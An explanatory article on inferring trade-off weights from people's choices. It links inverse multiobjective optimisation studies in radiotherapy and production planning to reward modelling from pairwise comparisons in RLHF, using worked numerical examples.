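# Inferring trade-off weights from people's choices: inverse multiobjective optimisation and reward learning from human feedback

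## Weighing several criteria, and learning a reward from comparisons

Inverse multiobjective optimisation and reward learning from human feedback both try to infer people's priorities from their choices. Inverse multiobjective optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics, works backwards from decisions to the criteria behind them and how much each one counted. Dong and Zeng (2018), in *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, mention a demonstration on cancer therapy in which researchers inferred the importance of several medical measures from a treatment plan. In reward learning, a machine learning method, people compare pairs of outputs from an AI system. Developers fit a model that scores outputs in line with those comparisons, then train the system to produce outputs that score highly.

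### Criteria, efficient choices and weights

A criterion is one respect in which a person judges an option. Criteria tend to conflict. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) gives the example of a bridge, which should be light, rigid and stable against failure. No design is the best possible in all three respects.

Some options are still plainly worse than others. An option is an efficient choice, or Pareto-optimal, if no other available option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, defines this for criteria where more is better, and Dong and Zeng define it for costs, where less is better, so the two definitions differ only in the direction of the inequalities.

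Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how a new drug works, and the chatbot could give any of four answers. A pharmacologist scores each answer out of ten for accuracy and for plain wording. Answer A is accurate but full of jargon. Answer C uses an everyday analogy that gets some of the science wrong. Answers B and D fall in between.

| Answer | Accuracy | Plainness | Weighted sum, with weight w on accuracy | Best when |
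|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 2 + 7w | w is above 4/7 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | w is between 3/7 and 4/7 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 9 − 7w | w is below 3/7 |
| D | 4 | 7 | 7 − 3w | never |

All four answers are efficient, because switching from any one to another improves the mark on one criterion and lowers it on the other. A fifth answer with marks of 5 and 5 would not be efficient, because B beats it on both. Efficiency alone therefore cannot determine which of the four to choose, so the patient needs some way to trade accuracy against plainness.

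The usual way to combine the marks is a weighted sum. Each criterion gets a trade-off weight, a non-negative number for how much it counts. The person multiplies each mark by its criterion's weight, adds up the results, and picks the option with the largest total. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so we can scale the weights to sum to one. With two criteria, we then need only one number, w, which is the weight on accuracy, and plainness gets 1 − w. Answer A scores 9w + 2(1 − w), which is 2 + 7w, and the other entries in the table are calculated the same way. A patient with w = 0.7 should get A, and one with w = 0.5 should get B. The best answer changes at w = 3/7 and w = 4/7, where two answers tie.

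A weight means little without the scales used for the marks. If the pharmacologist marked plainness out of a hundred, giving A 20 and B 60, the same patient would need a weight above 40/43, or about 0.93, to prefer A. Ceyhan gives this dependence on scales and units as one reason people struggle to state their weights when an optimisation program requires them.

### When weights can reach every efficient choice

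Answer D beats C only when w is above 1/2 and beats B only when w is below 1/3. No weight meets both conditions, so no weight makes D the best of the four, even though D is efficient.

An option that maximises the weighted sum is nearly always efficient. De Weer and colleagues note that it is always efficient if every weight is positive. If a weight is zero, it may not be. For example, someone who gives plainness no weight would be indifferent between A and an answer with marks of 9 and 1, although A is clearly better. Dong and Zeng add that if only one option maximises the sum, it is efficient even if some of the weights are zero.

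If the problem is convex, every efficient choice is best under some set of weights, but this can fail otherwise. For criteria where more is better, convexity means that one can blend any two available options into a third that scores at least as high on each criterion as the same blend of their scores. An investor choosing between two funds, for example, can split the money between them. Dong and Zeng confine their method to convex problems, as does most work on inferring parameters from decisions.

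D remains efficient because the chatbot cannot mix answers. A half-and-half mixture of B and C would have marks of 4 and 7.5, which would beat D. However, D's weighted sum never exceeds the average of B's and C's, and at every weight at least one of those two does better than D. An efficient choice is called supported if some weights would select it, so A, B and C are supported and D is not.

Cases like D are common. *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019), a paper on problems whose variables take whole-number values, notes that weighted sums can be relied on only for the supported solutions, while most efficient solutions may be unsupported. De Weer and colleagues found the same problem in designing load-bearing structures. In their computations, the sets of efficient designs could bend inwards and break into separate pieces, although engineers had often reported smooth,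 convex sets. The weighted-sum method left gaps.

A patient could reasonably choose D by requiring a plainness mark of at least 7 and then taking the most accurate answer that qualifies. Engineers call this the ε-constraint method, and De Weer and colleagues cite a theorem that it can reach every efficient choice if the minimum marks are set suitably. A failure to find weights that select D therefore reflects a limit of the weighted sum rather than a mistake by the patient.

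### The forward problem and the inverse problem

The discussion so far has gone from weights to choices. In their survey *Inverse Optimization*, Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) call this the forward problem, which is to find the best option given the criteria, the weights and the available options. The inverse problem is to start from the decision and find the parameters that would make it the best option, or close to it. Those parameters may be in the objective, in the constraints that determine which options are available, or in both.

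For the four answers, the solution to the forward problem with w = 0.7 is A, which totals 6.9 against 6 for B. The inverse problem is to infer w from the choice. An observer who knows the marks and sees the patient pick A can conclude that w lies between 4/7 and 1. Weights rationalise a choice if they make it the best available, so any w in this range rationalises A. A choice of B gives a narrower range, between 3/7 and 4/7, and no value of w rationalises D.

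Chan and colleagues divide methods by how they handle a case like D. Classical methods require an exact fit, so they find no solution. Data-driven methods accept an imperfect fit and minimise some measure of the misfit, such as how far the chosen option falls short of the best one. By that measure, D comes closest at w = 3/7, where it scores 2/7 of a mark less than B and C. This result is only as reliable as the assumption that the patient was adding up weighted marks.

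Most inverse methods assume a single objective shared by everyone observed, and attribute differences between decisions to error. Dong and Zeng object that this can corrupt the inference when people are trading off several criteria differently. The multiobjective version treats each decision as a noisy efficient choice. The observer sees each person's choice but not the weights that led to it.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

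A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, and it reproduces the bad patterns in that text along with the good ones. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the dominant technique for closing the gap between such a model and one that serves people's goals. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks the technique into three steps. Developers first train the model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model against the reward model's scores.

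The comparisons come from raters, who see a prompt and two outputs and say which output is better. Developers ask for comparisons because judging an output is easier than writing one. For example, many people who could not write a good explanation of a drug can tell which of two explanations is better.

To get from comparisons to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a statistical paper of 1952. It gives each output a score r, and sets the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B at

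P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of three points gives 95. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. If a rater's scores were the weighted sums in the table with w = 0.7, that rater would choose A over B about 71 per cent of the time and A over C about 94 per cent of the time. The model thus has room for a rater who sometimes picks the answer with the lower score, and it expects this mostly when the two scores are close.

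Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. Suppose ten raters compare A with B and seven choose A. With no other data, the best fit puts A's score log(7/3), or about 0.85, above B's. The difference is the same whether all ten raters mildly prefer A, or seven strongly prefer A and three strongly prefer B.

A real reward model must also score outputs that no rater has seen, so developers cannot simply give each output a number of its own. They take a language model, replace its last layer with one that produces a single score, and adjust the network to minimise the average of

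−log σ(r(preferred output) − r(rejected output))

over all the comparisons. For a pair that the network already ranks correctly by two points, this loss is 0.13. For a pair that it ranks wrongly by two points the loss is 2.13, and most of the pressure to change comes from pairs of that sort.

The score is a weighted sum, much like the patient's. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write it as r = η·φ, where φ is a list of features, numbers that the network computes from the prompt and the output, and η is a list of coefficients. With φ held fixed, fitting η is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two outputs' features. In practice, developers adjust the features as well as the coefficients. In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, φ has 4,096 entries, none of which has a label such as "accuracy". The coefficients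 can be negative, and one set of them serves all the raters. The resulting score includes whatever trade-off between accuracy and plainness the raters had in mind, but nobody can identify it by inspecting η. Lambert says that such a model at best compresses many dimensions of preference into one number.

### From the score to the trained system

In the last step, developers train the language model to produce outputs with high scores. Liu and colleagues explain that if the model is trained only to maximise the score, it may exploit weaknesses of the reward model without becoming any better. Developers therefore usually maximise the expected score minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the model from the instruction-following step.

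The optimal model for this objective gives each output its old probability multiplied by exp(r/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If a chatbot starts out equally likely to give any of the four answers, and the score is the weighted sum with w = 0.7, then after training at τ = 1 it gives A 62 per cent of the time and B 25 per cent. At τ = 0.25 it gives A 97 per cent of the time. With w = 0.5 instead, training at τ = 0.25 leads it to give B 71 per cent of the time. A modest error in the weights can thus change which answer most patients see.

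### Comparisons in current practice

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers increasingly use rewards that a program can check for mathematics and code, and use comparisons mainly for style and other qualities that are hard to specify. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports fitting a reward model to human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry objective above, starting from a 72-billion-parameter language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material used in the later stages of training, and Google (2026) repeats this in a July training-data summary.

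The raters are often professionals. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, report that the major companies employ full-time teams of raters, and that ChatGPT also occasionally shows ordinary users two responses and asks which they prefer. Users know best what they were asking for, but they don't have to read both responses before choosing. Either way, each record contains only a prompt, two responses and a binary label. Some developers have asked raters how strongly they prefer one response, on scales of up to eight points, and then reduced the answer to a binary label before training.

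Many projects collect no new comparisons from people. Some use another AI model to make the comparisons, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is not public. Others reuse an existing reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, used an open reward model and took only the prompts, not the raters' verdicts, from a well-known set of human comparisons. The new system therefore inherited whatever trade-offs that reward model had learned. The recipe also subtracted a penalty for length, which amounts to adding brevity as a criterion and setting its weight by hand.

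Inferring weights from comparisons dates back to at least 1976, when Zionts and Wallenius published a method, described by Ceyhan, that asks a decision maker to compare pairs of options and finds weights compatible with the answers. The method deals with one person and with criteria that everyone involved can name. Inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour, also links inverse optimisation to reward modelling. Chan and colleagues count it as a kind of inverse optimisation, and Lambert calls it closely related to reward modelling, while noting that the RLHF literature seldom mentions it.

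Inverse multiobjective optimisation is hard to apply directly to raters' comparisons because it assumes that a person could choose from the whole range of options and took one that was efficient, or nearly so. A rater has seen only two outputs, may think little of either, and might answer differently tomorrow. No expert has scored the outputs for accuracy and plainness. The next rater may also care about other things, and Lambert lists it as an open question whether developers should treat disagreement among raters as noise or as a signal. Can a method built for optimal decisions recover the weights behind such comparisons?

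## Recovering weights from a decision when the criteria are known

In the simplest inverse problem, an observer knows the criteria, can measure them, knows which options the decision maker had, and has to infer only the weights. Much of the research on this case concerns radiotherapy for prostate cancer. A treatment planner has to get enough radiation into the tumour while sparing the bladder, the rectum and the tops of the thigh bones. The planner puts a weight on each organ, and an optimisation program then finds the beam intensities. Planners traditionally choose the weights by trial and error, as Chan and Lee (2017) explain in *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization*. Weights recovered from a hospital's past treatments reflect compromises its doctors accepted, so they could save planners much of this trial and error on new patients.

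### Conditions on the weights

Suppose three beams can reach a tumour, and the planner decides what share of the required dose each delivers. The table gives the dose each organ would receive if a single beam delivered the entire required dose. Lower organ doses are better, and w is the weight on the bladder.

| Beam | Bladder dose | Rectum dose | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 − 4w |
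| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 + 4w |

If the planner splits the job between beams, each resulting dose is the average of the beams' doses, weighted by their shares. The forward problem is to choose the shares that give the lowest weighted sum. It is a linear program because the sum and the constraints are linear in the shares.

Every linear program has a companion problem, its dual, which sets a limit on how good any solution can be. Here the dual is to find the largest number p that does not exceed the weighted sum of any beam. A plan's sum is an average of its beams' sums, so no plan can get below p, and a plan that reaches p must be optimal. A plan is therefore the best available under w exactly when some p satisfies

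p ≤ 5 − 4w, p ≤ 2, p ≤ 1 + 4w, and p = the plan's weighted sum.

Once we have observed the plan, these conditions are linear in w and p, so finding the weights is also a linear program and about as easy to solve as the forward problem.

If the planner used only beam 2, the weighted sum is 2, and the conditions hold for any w between 1/4 and 3/4. If the planner split the dose equally between beams 1 and 2, the bladder gets 1.5 and the rectum 3.5, and the conditions hold only at w = 3/4. The mixed plan determines a single weight because a planner would mix two beams only if they had the same weighted sum.

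In general, let x be the list of decisions, α the list of weights, and C a table with one row per criterion, so that Cx lists the criteria's values. The planner minimises αᵀCx subject to the constraints Ax = b and x ≥ 0. The weights α rationalise an observed decision x̂ if some list of numbers p satisfies Aᵀp ≤ Cᵀα and bᵀp = αᵀCx̂.

### Decisions that no weights explain

Now suppose the planner gave three quarters of the dose through beam 1 and a quarter through beam 3. The bladder gets 2 and the rectum 4. This plan is not efficient, because delivering 40 per cent through beam 1 and 60 per cent through beam 2 would lower these doses to 1.6 and 3.2.

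No weights make it optimal. To see this, call the two weights α₁ and α₂ and drop the requirement that they sum to one. The condition for beam 2 becomes 2α₁ + 4α₂ ≤ 2α₁ + 2α₂, so α₂ must be zero. The condition for beam 1 then becomes 2α₁ ≤ α₁, so α₁ must also be zero. With both weights at zero, every plan is equally good, so we learn nothing about the planner from this solution.

Real decisions are often like this. Chan and Lee point out that someone may have adjusted a plan after the optimisation or reached it by rules of thumb, and that the observer's model may simplify the planner's real problem. When the options are discrete, even a flawless decision can fail the test, as answer D did.

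### Weights that make a decision nearly efficient

Chan, Craig, Lee and Sharpe (2014) dealt with inefficient decisions by relaxing the last condition. Their method finds the weights, and the numbers p, that

minimise ε subject to Aᵀp ≤ Cᵀα, αᵀCx̂ = ε bᵀp, α ≥ 0, and weights that sum to one.

The quantity ε is the decision's weighted sum divided by the lowest sum any plan could achieve with the same weights. If the decision is optimal, ε equals one and the method gives the same answer as before. A value of 1.1 means that the decision's weighted sum is 10 per cent higher than the lowest achievable.

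For the plan with doses of 2 and 4, the weighted sum is 4 − 2w, and the best available sum is 2 when w is between 1/4 and 3/4. The ratio of the two sums falls to 1.25 at w = 3/4 and rises after that, so the method returns 3/4. One can also measure the misfit by the difference between the sums. Here the difference is also smallest at 3/4, where it is 0.5, but in other problems the two measures can give different weights.

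Small changes in the decision can greatly change the estimate. A plan with doses of 2.9 to the bladder and 3.1 to the rectum yields w = 3/4, while one with the doses swapped yields w = 1/4. Babier, Chan and colleagues, in *Model Fitting in Generalized Inverse Linear Optimization*, review a theorem that explains such jumps. When an observer infers a whole linear objective from one feasible decision, a best-fitting objective is always perpendicular to the constraint nearest to that decision, and a small error in the record can change which constraint is nearest. Babier and colleagues also prove that, for the difference measure, fitting one objective to many feasible decisions is equivalent to fitting it to their average, so if two planners had opposite priorities, the method would fit an average plan that neither of them made.

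### Keeping the original balance

Inferred weights are useful only if optimising with them gives a plan similar to the original. At w = 3/4, the efficient plan corresponding to doses of 2 to the bladder and 4 to the rectum has doses of 1.6 and 3.2. Both doses are 20 per cent lower, and the rectum still gets twice as much as the bladder. Chan and Lee call this relative trade-off preservation. The 2014 method has this property for every criterion with a positive weight, and Chan and Lee extended the method from linear to convex problems.

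Their method first looks for the plan. Writing f_k(x) for the value of criterion k under plan x, it finds the plan and the smallest factor ε for which

f_k(x) ≤ ε f_k(x̂) for every criterion k.

In the example, this factor is 0.8, the reciprocal of the 1.25 above. The weights come from the solution's Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much each of these requirements stops ε from falling further. If a requirement has slack, its criterion gets a weight of zero. This happens when the original plan was so poor on one criterion that no efficient plan has the same proportions.

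Chan and Lee recommend the relative version when the criteria have different units or ranges. When the units and ranges match, the user can instead require every criterion to change by the same amount, which gives doses of 1.5 and 3.5 in the example. In the most general version, the user supplies an exchange rate for each pair of criteria. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what counts as an equal change.

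All the versions assume that the planner fell short evenly across the criteria. Suppose a planner cared equally about both organs and aimed for beam 2's doses of 2 and 2, but by mistake delivered 4 to the rectum. The inferred weight on the bladder would then be three times the weight on the rectum. With a single decision, the data could not correct this error.

Other inverse methods can distort the balance much more. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011) developed one that finds the weights for which the optimality conditions come closest to holding. They set one weight to 1 to rule out the all-zero solution. In a small example by Chan and Lee, a decision scores 13.25 on one criterion and 9.65 on the other, where lower is better. If the user sets the first weight to 1, the method returns weights of 1 and 0, and the best decision under those weights scores 7.24 and 11.91. If the user sets the second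 weight to 1 instead, the weights are 0 and 1 and the scores are 11.91 and 7.24. This happens because smaller weights can make the violations of the conditions smaller, so the method tends to shrink every weight that the user has not fixed.

### Tests on radiotherapy plans

Chan and Lee compared the methods on 24 prostate treatments from the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. They used five criteria: the bladder, the rectum, the two femoral heads (the tops of the thigh bones) and a ring of healthy tissue around the tumour. Each criterion added up the squared excess of radiation above a threshold, which was 30 gray for the femoral heads and 50 gray for the rest. For each treatment, they inferred weights, solved the forward problem with them, and compared the new plan with the original. The results for the first patient, as ratios of the new value to the old, were:

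| Criterion | Keshavarz method, bladder weight fixed | Keshavarz method, rectum weight fixed | Trade-off preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder | 0.653 | 0.837 | 0.812 |
| Rectum | 1.000 | 0.823 | 0.812 |
| Left femoral head | 1.143 | 0.232 | 0.812 |
| Right femoral head | 0.671 | 0.177 | 0.809 |
| Ring | 0.929 | 0.614 | 0.812 |

With the weights rescaled to sum to one, the Keshavarz method put 97 per cent of the weight on the bladder when the user fixed the bladder's weight, and 87 per cent on the rectum when the user fixed the rectum's. Across all 24 patients, the variance of the five ratios averaged 0.938 for that method and 0.004 for trade-off preservation. For this comparison, Chan and Lee helped the Keshavarz method by fixing whichever weight their own method found to be largest.

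The variance result is partly built in, since trade-off preservation aims for equal ratios. A more independent test is whether the new plans would be acceptable in a clinic. The hospital requires that less than half of the rectum receive more than 50 gray. For the first patient, the Keshavarz plan with the bladder's weight fixed broke this rule, while the trade-off-preserving plan distributed the dose much as the original had. The better fit took about 30 minutes per patient to compute instead of 23 seconds, but an approximate version took under 10 minutes and was nearly as good.

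The weights are hard to interpret because the criteria are sums of squared excess doses, and their scales depend on the size and position of each patient's organs. Trade-off preservation put 94 per cent of the weight on the rectum for the first patient and 93 per cent on the bladder for the second, but we can't conclude from this that the doctors reversed their priorities.

The cause of the misfit is also unclear. For the three patients whose results Chan and Lee give in detail, the new plans cut nearly every criterion by 19 to 29 per cent. Planners may have missed those improvements, or they may have given them up for something outside the five criteria. The second explanation is quite plausible, since hospitals usually design treatments with more criteria.

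### Choosing the criteria from a long list

In *Objective Selection for Cancer Treatment*, Ajayi, Lee and Schaefer asked which criteria to include. They listed 32 candidates covering six parts of the body, such as the maximum dose to the bladder, the average dose to the rectum above a threshold, and the unevenness of the dose across the target. They aimed to find at most six criteria, with weights, that would make the observed plans as close to efficient as possible.

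There are more than 900,000 ways to choose six criteria from 32, and each one requires its own optimisation. Ajayi and colleagues therefore used a greedy search, which takes only 177 optimisations. It starts with the single criterion that gives the smallest misfit, then repeatedly adds the one that reduces the misfit most until it has six. Their misfit measure is the ratio from the 2014 method, so 1 is a perfect fit.

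Six criteria did almost as well as all 32. For the first patient, the misfit was 1.108 with the six chosen by greedy search and 1.102 with all 32. Three other search methods chose different sets for the same patient, with misfits between 1.110 and 1.121. All four sets included the maximum dose to the rectum, and three included the maximum dose to the bladder. The greedy set shared four of its six criteria with one of the other sets, but only one criterion with another. A planner could use any of the four sets to produce similar treatments, but the small differences in misfit are only weak evidence of which criteria the original planner cared about.

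Ajayi and colleagues also chose one set of criteria using 18 patients and tried it on six others. The misfit for those six was between 1.06 and 1.10, never more than about 0.01 above the misfit with all 32 criteria. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they refitted the weights to each new patient's own plan and so tested only the criteria. All six patients also came from the half of the sample whose plans were easiest to fit.

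Sharing the weights as well as the criteria worked less well. When all 18 training patients shared one set of weights, the misfit exceeded 1.3 for ten of them, compared with two when they shared only the criteria. It reached 1.77 for one patient, whose misfit was 1.25 with individual weights. The two procedures also selected criteria differently, which may explain part of the gap. Still, weights on physical doses seem to depend on the patient's anatomy as well as on the planner's priorities.

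By the simplest of three distance measures, plans based on the greedy search matched the clinical dose distribution for the bladder better than plans based on random sets of criteria for 23 of the 24 patients, though random selection is an easy standard to beat. Chan and Lee describe their inputs as treatments that the hospital delivered. But Ajayi and colleagues, who took their data from Chan and Lee's paper and the 2014 one, call the data sets synthetic and say that the earlier researchers built them to resemble clinical data. Success on synthetic data shows that the methods can recover a known kind of plan, but it tells us less about how doctors make trade-offs.

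### Production planning at Dow

Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, used real plans and then asked a planner about the results. They studied a plant, owned by the chemical company Dow, that makes eight products in a fixed order. The planners decide how long to make each product before switching to the next. In an interview, a planner helped identify seven possible criteria: the cost of holding stock, four penalties for having too little or too much stock at the start or end of a production run, irregular cycle lengths, and idle time.

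The decisions involve whole numbers of batches, so the researchers could not use duality. Instead, they required the planner's actual plan to score at least as well as every feasible alternative, to within an error that the method minimises. There are too many alternatives to list, so the computer starts with initial weights and finds the best plan under them. If that plan beats the planner's by more than the allowed error, the computer adds the new plan to a list of alternatives, adjusts the weights and repeats the search.

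Dixit and colleagues had 70 plans, each covering 200 time periods. They fitted the weights to 50 plans and predicted the other 20, repeating this with five random splits. A model that considered only the cost of holding stock predicted far lower stock levels than the planners chose. The prediction error fell when the researchers added the four stock penalties, fell again when they added the last two criteria, and fell further when they let the weights vary over time and between products. Predictions were worse for later periods. The planner confirmed that planners take less care over those periods because they will revise the plan before those periods arrive.

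The inferred weight on the cost of holding stock was zero, and the weight on shortages was much larger than the weight on surpluses. The researchers turned the weights into 11 statements about how planners think, and the planner agreed with nine. Some of those were easy to agree with, such as the statement that planners want to avoid idle time, so the two that the planner didn't agree with are more informative.

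The first mistaken conclusion was that planners care more about stock at the end of a production run than at the start. The planner said that, if anything, the reverse was true, and the weights also reversed once the researchers let them vary over time. The original weights were wrong because the model was too simple, even though it predicted fairly well. The second mistaken conclusion was that planners weigh idle time against stock levels. The planner said they almost never idle the plant on purpose. A few historical plans contained short gaps, perhaps for unrecorded reasons, and the method had to treat those gaps as choices.

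### What these studies had that reward learning often lacks

In all of these studies, researchers could calculate the criteria. A computer can work out the dose to each small block of tissue from the beam intensities, and the stock of each product from the production schedule. Researchers have no similar way to calculate whether an explanation of a drug is accurate or plainly worded. Some reward models use named criteria, but people or other AI models have to supply the scores, which adds another source of error.

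The researchers also knew what else the decision maker could have done. Both ways of fitting the weights depend on this, because they compare the decision with the best alternative. By contrast, nobody can list every answer a chatbot might give, and a rater's choice between two answers cannot show how far the preferred one falls short of the best.

The decision makers were specialists who had time to revise their work, so it is reasonable to assume that their decisions were nearly efficient. Treatment planners adjust a plan repeatedly before anyone uses it, and the Dow planners had years of experience. But the inferred weights could still depend on which weight the user fixed, on whether the model let priorities change over time, and on gaps in the record. At Dow, an interview exposed two of the mistakes. Developers could run a similar check by showing raters the weights inferred from their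 comparisons, if the criteria have names the raters understand.

Dixit and colleagues treated the several people who made the Dow plans as one decision maker with one set of priorities. This assumption may be reasonable for colleagues who run the same plant under the same business rules, but it is much less so for raters who have never met and judge answers on many different subjects.

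## Recovering criteria and the spread of weights from many people's decisions

When decisions come from many people, Dong and Zeng assume that everyone has the same criteria and options but weighs the criteria differently. Their method estimates any unknown parts of the shared criteria or constraints, and then how the weights vary across the group. They argue that a company with many customers needs to understand this spread more than any one customer's exact weights. A developer who trains one chatbot on the judgements of many raters is in a similar position.

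### How pooling can reverse the answer

In Dong and Zeng's opening example, people want to minimise two quantities, x₁ and x₂. Their options form a triangle with corners O at (0, 0), A at (−0.2, 1.2) and B at (1.2, −0.2). The efficient choices are the points on the sides OA and OB. Moving from O towards A lowers x₁ but raises x₂ by six times as much, while moving from O towards B lowers x₂ but raises x₁ by six times as much. Suppose people's choices are spread evenly over the half of OA nearest A and the half of OB nearest B.

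An analyst who believes that all these people are minimising the same weighted sum will treat the differences between their decisions as noise. The least-squares estimate of the decision they were all aiming for is the average, (0.375, 0.375). This point is inside the triangle, and an interior point can be optimal for a linear objective only if both coefficients are zero, which makes every option equally good. If the analyst rules this out by requiring a point on the boundary, the closest one is (0.5, 0.5), in the middle of the side AB. This point is optimal when the objective is to minimise −x₁ − x₂, which is the same as maximising x₁ + x₂. The analyst would therefore conclude that people want more of both quantities, although everyone actually wants less.

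With two criteria and separate weights for each person, the model fits every decision exactly. Someone who stops partway along OA must be indifferent between O and A, which happens only if x₁ has a weight of 6/7. Someone who stops partway along OB gives x₁ a weight of 1/7.

The reversal depends on the gap in the middle, where nobody chooses. If people's choices had been spread evenly over both sides, the average would have been (0.25, 0.25), which is closer to OA and OB than to AB. The pooled fit would then have had the right signs, but would have put 6/7 of the weight on one of the two quantities for no good reason.

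Pooling does make sense for repeated records of a single decision. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026), in *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, fit one optimal decision to all of a person's records. They prove that, with N records and squared loss, the expected distance between the estimate and the true decision is at most 2σ/√N, where σ² is the expected squared size of the noise. They tested this on national survey data from women with hypertension and diabetes or prediabetes, averaging each woman's diet reports separately. Even with this pooling, the records in linear problems are usually consistent with a range of objectives.

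### Distance from the efficient set

To use Dong and Zeng's method, an analyst writes down how many criteria there are and what form they take, but leaves some coefficients in the criteria or constraints unknown. For example, the analyst may know that investors care about return and risk without knowing what returns they expect. Call the unknown coefficients θ, and let X_E(θ) be the set of efficient choices that they imply. The loss for an observed decision y is its squared distance from the nearest efficient choice:

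l(y, θ) = min ‖y − x‖² over all x in X_E(θ).

The analyst looks for the θ that minimises the average loss over all N decisions. This loss contains no weights, so the analyst can compute it without knowing anyone's priorities. It measures misfit as the distance between decisions, such as the shares of an investor's money in each stock, whereas the radiotherapy studies compared a plan's weighted sum with the best achievable sum.

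The difficulty is that there is usually no formula for the efficient set. In a convex problem every efficient choice is best under some weights, so the analyst could add a set of unknown weights for each person. But the problem would then grow with every new person, and the unknown weights would multiply the unknown coefficients, which makes it very hard to solve. Dong and Zeng instead draw up a list of K weight vectors, w₁ to w_K, spread evenly over all possible weights. For a given θ, each vector w_k has a best decision x_k, and the approximate loss is

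l_K(y, θ) = min ‖y − x_k‖² over k = 1, …, K.

With two criteria and K = 11, for instance, the weights on the first criterion could be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. This approximation never understates the true loss, because it leaves out some efficient choices. Adding weights to the list never makes the fit worse, and the length of the list does not depend on the number of people.

When the analyst knows a little about a person's priorities, for example that an investor is cautious, the method can restrict that person to part of the list and give their decision extra influence on the fit.

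### Alternating between weights and criteria

Suppose four households set their thermostats to 16, 18.8, 19.2 and 22 degrees. Each trades off its heating bill against warmth. The bill criterion is (x − 16)², where x is the setting. The warmth criterion is (x − t)², where t is a comfortable temperature that all the households agree on but the analyst does not know. A household that puts weight w on warmth does best by choosing 16 + w(t − 16). The analyst considers three possible weights, 0, 1/2 and 1, and starts by guessing that t is 20.

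The procedure assigns each household to the weight whose best setting is closest to the household's actual setting. It then finds the t that best fits those assignments and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

| Round | t | Best settings for w = 0, 1/2 and 1 | Settings assigned to w = 0 | To w = 1/2 | To w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 16, 18, 20 | 16 | 18.8 | 19.2, 22 |
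| 2 | 20.7 | 16, 18.4, 20.7 | 16 | 18.8, 19.2 | 22 |
| 3 | 22 | 16, 19, 22 | 16 | 18.8, 19.2 | 22 |

The analyst estimates that t is 22 degrees and that the households' weights are 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Counting the households at each weight gives the estimated spread.

Dong and Zeng adapted this procedure from K-means clustering, a standard way to sort data into K groups so that each point is near the average of its group. The centre of a group can be anywhere in ordinary K-means, but here it must be the best decision under one of the listed weights, so changing the criteria usually moves several centres together. To get their starting criteria, Dong and Zeng run ordinary K-means on the decisions and fit the criteria to the resulting group averages, whereas the analyst above started from a guess.

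The similarity to K-means also saves a great deal of computation. For a group C_k with average ȳ_k, the total squared distance from its members to the centre x_k is

|C_k| · ‖ȳ_k − x_k‖² + a term that does not depend on θ,

where |C_k| is the number of members. To refit the criteria, the computer therefore needs only the average and size of each group. With 50,000 decisions and 21 weights, each refit involves at most 21 points.

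Neither step can increase the average loss, and there are only finitely many ways to assign people to weights, so the procedure must stop. It may stop at a local optimum, where neither step improves the fit but a different starting point might have led to a better one. The proof also assumes that the computer solves each refit exactly, which is hard for all but small problems. In one test, solving the fitting problem directly took 705 seconds for 20 decisions and 11 weights, and with 21 weights it produced no reasonable estimate within three hours. Dong and Zeng therefore used a heuristic, the alternating direction method of multipliers, which splits the decisions into small batches, fits each batch separately and pulls the estimates towards agreement. This took 67 seconds with 11 weights and 123 seconds with 21, but it is not guaranteed to find the best fit.

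### What Dong and Zeng prove

For noisy decisions, Dong and Zeng prove that the expected loss of the fitted model converges to the lowest that any allowed θ could achieve as N and K both grow. The problem must be convex, and the options, the observed decisions and the possible values of θ must all lie within fixed bounds. The criteria must also be strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at or above some fixed rate in every direction. The two thermostat criteria meet this condition, but the organ doses in the three-beam example do not, because they are linear in the beams' shares.

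Dong and Zeng call this a result about prediction, which is true only in a narrow sense. The loss compares a new decision with the nearest efficient choice, which an analyst can identify only after seeing the decision. A low loss means that new decisions will fall close to the fitted efficient set. To predict where on that set the next person will choose, the analyst needs the estimated spread of weights.

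They also give a bound for finite data. For a fixed list of K weights, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss exceeds the average loss on the observed decisions by at most

(1/√N) · [2K(B² + 2BR) + (B + R)² √(log(1/δ)/2)],

where B and R are the greatest possible sizes of an available and an observed decision. The bound is loose. If B and R are both 1, δ is 0.05 and the analyst has 50,000 decisions and 21 weights, the excess could still be as large as 0.59. Since the bound also grows with K, a longer list of weights makes the guarantee weaker, although in the experiments it made the estimates better.

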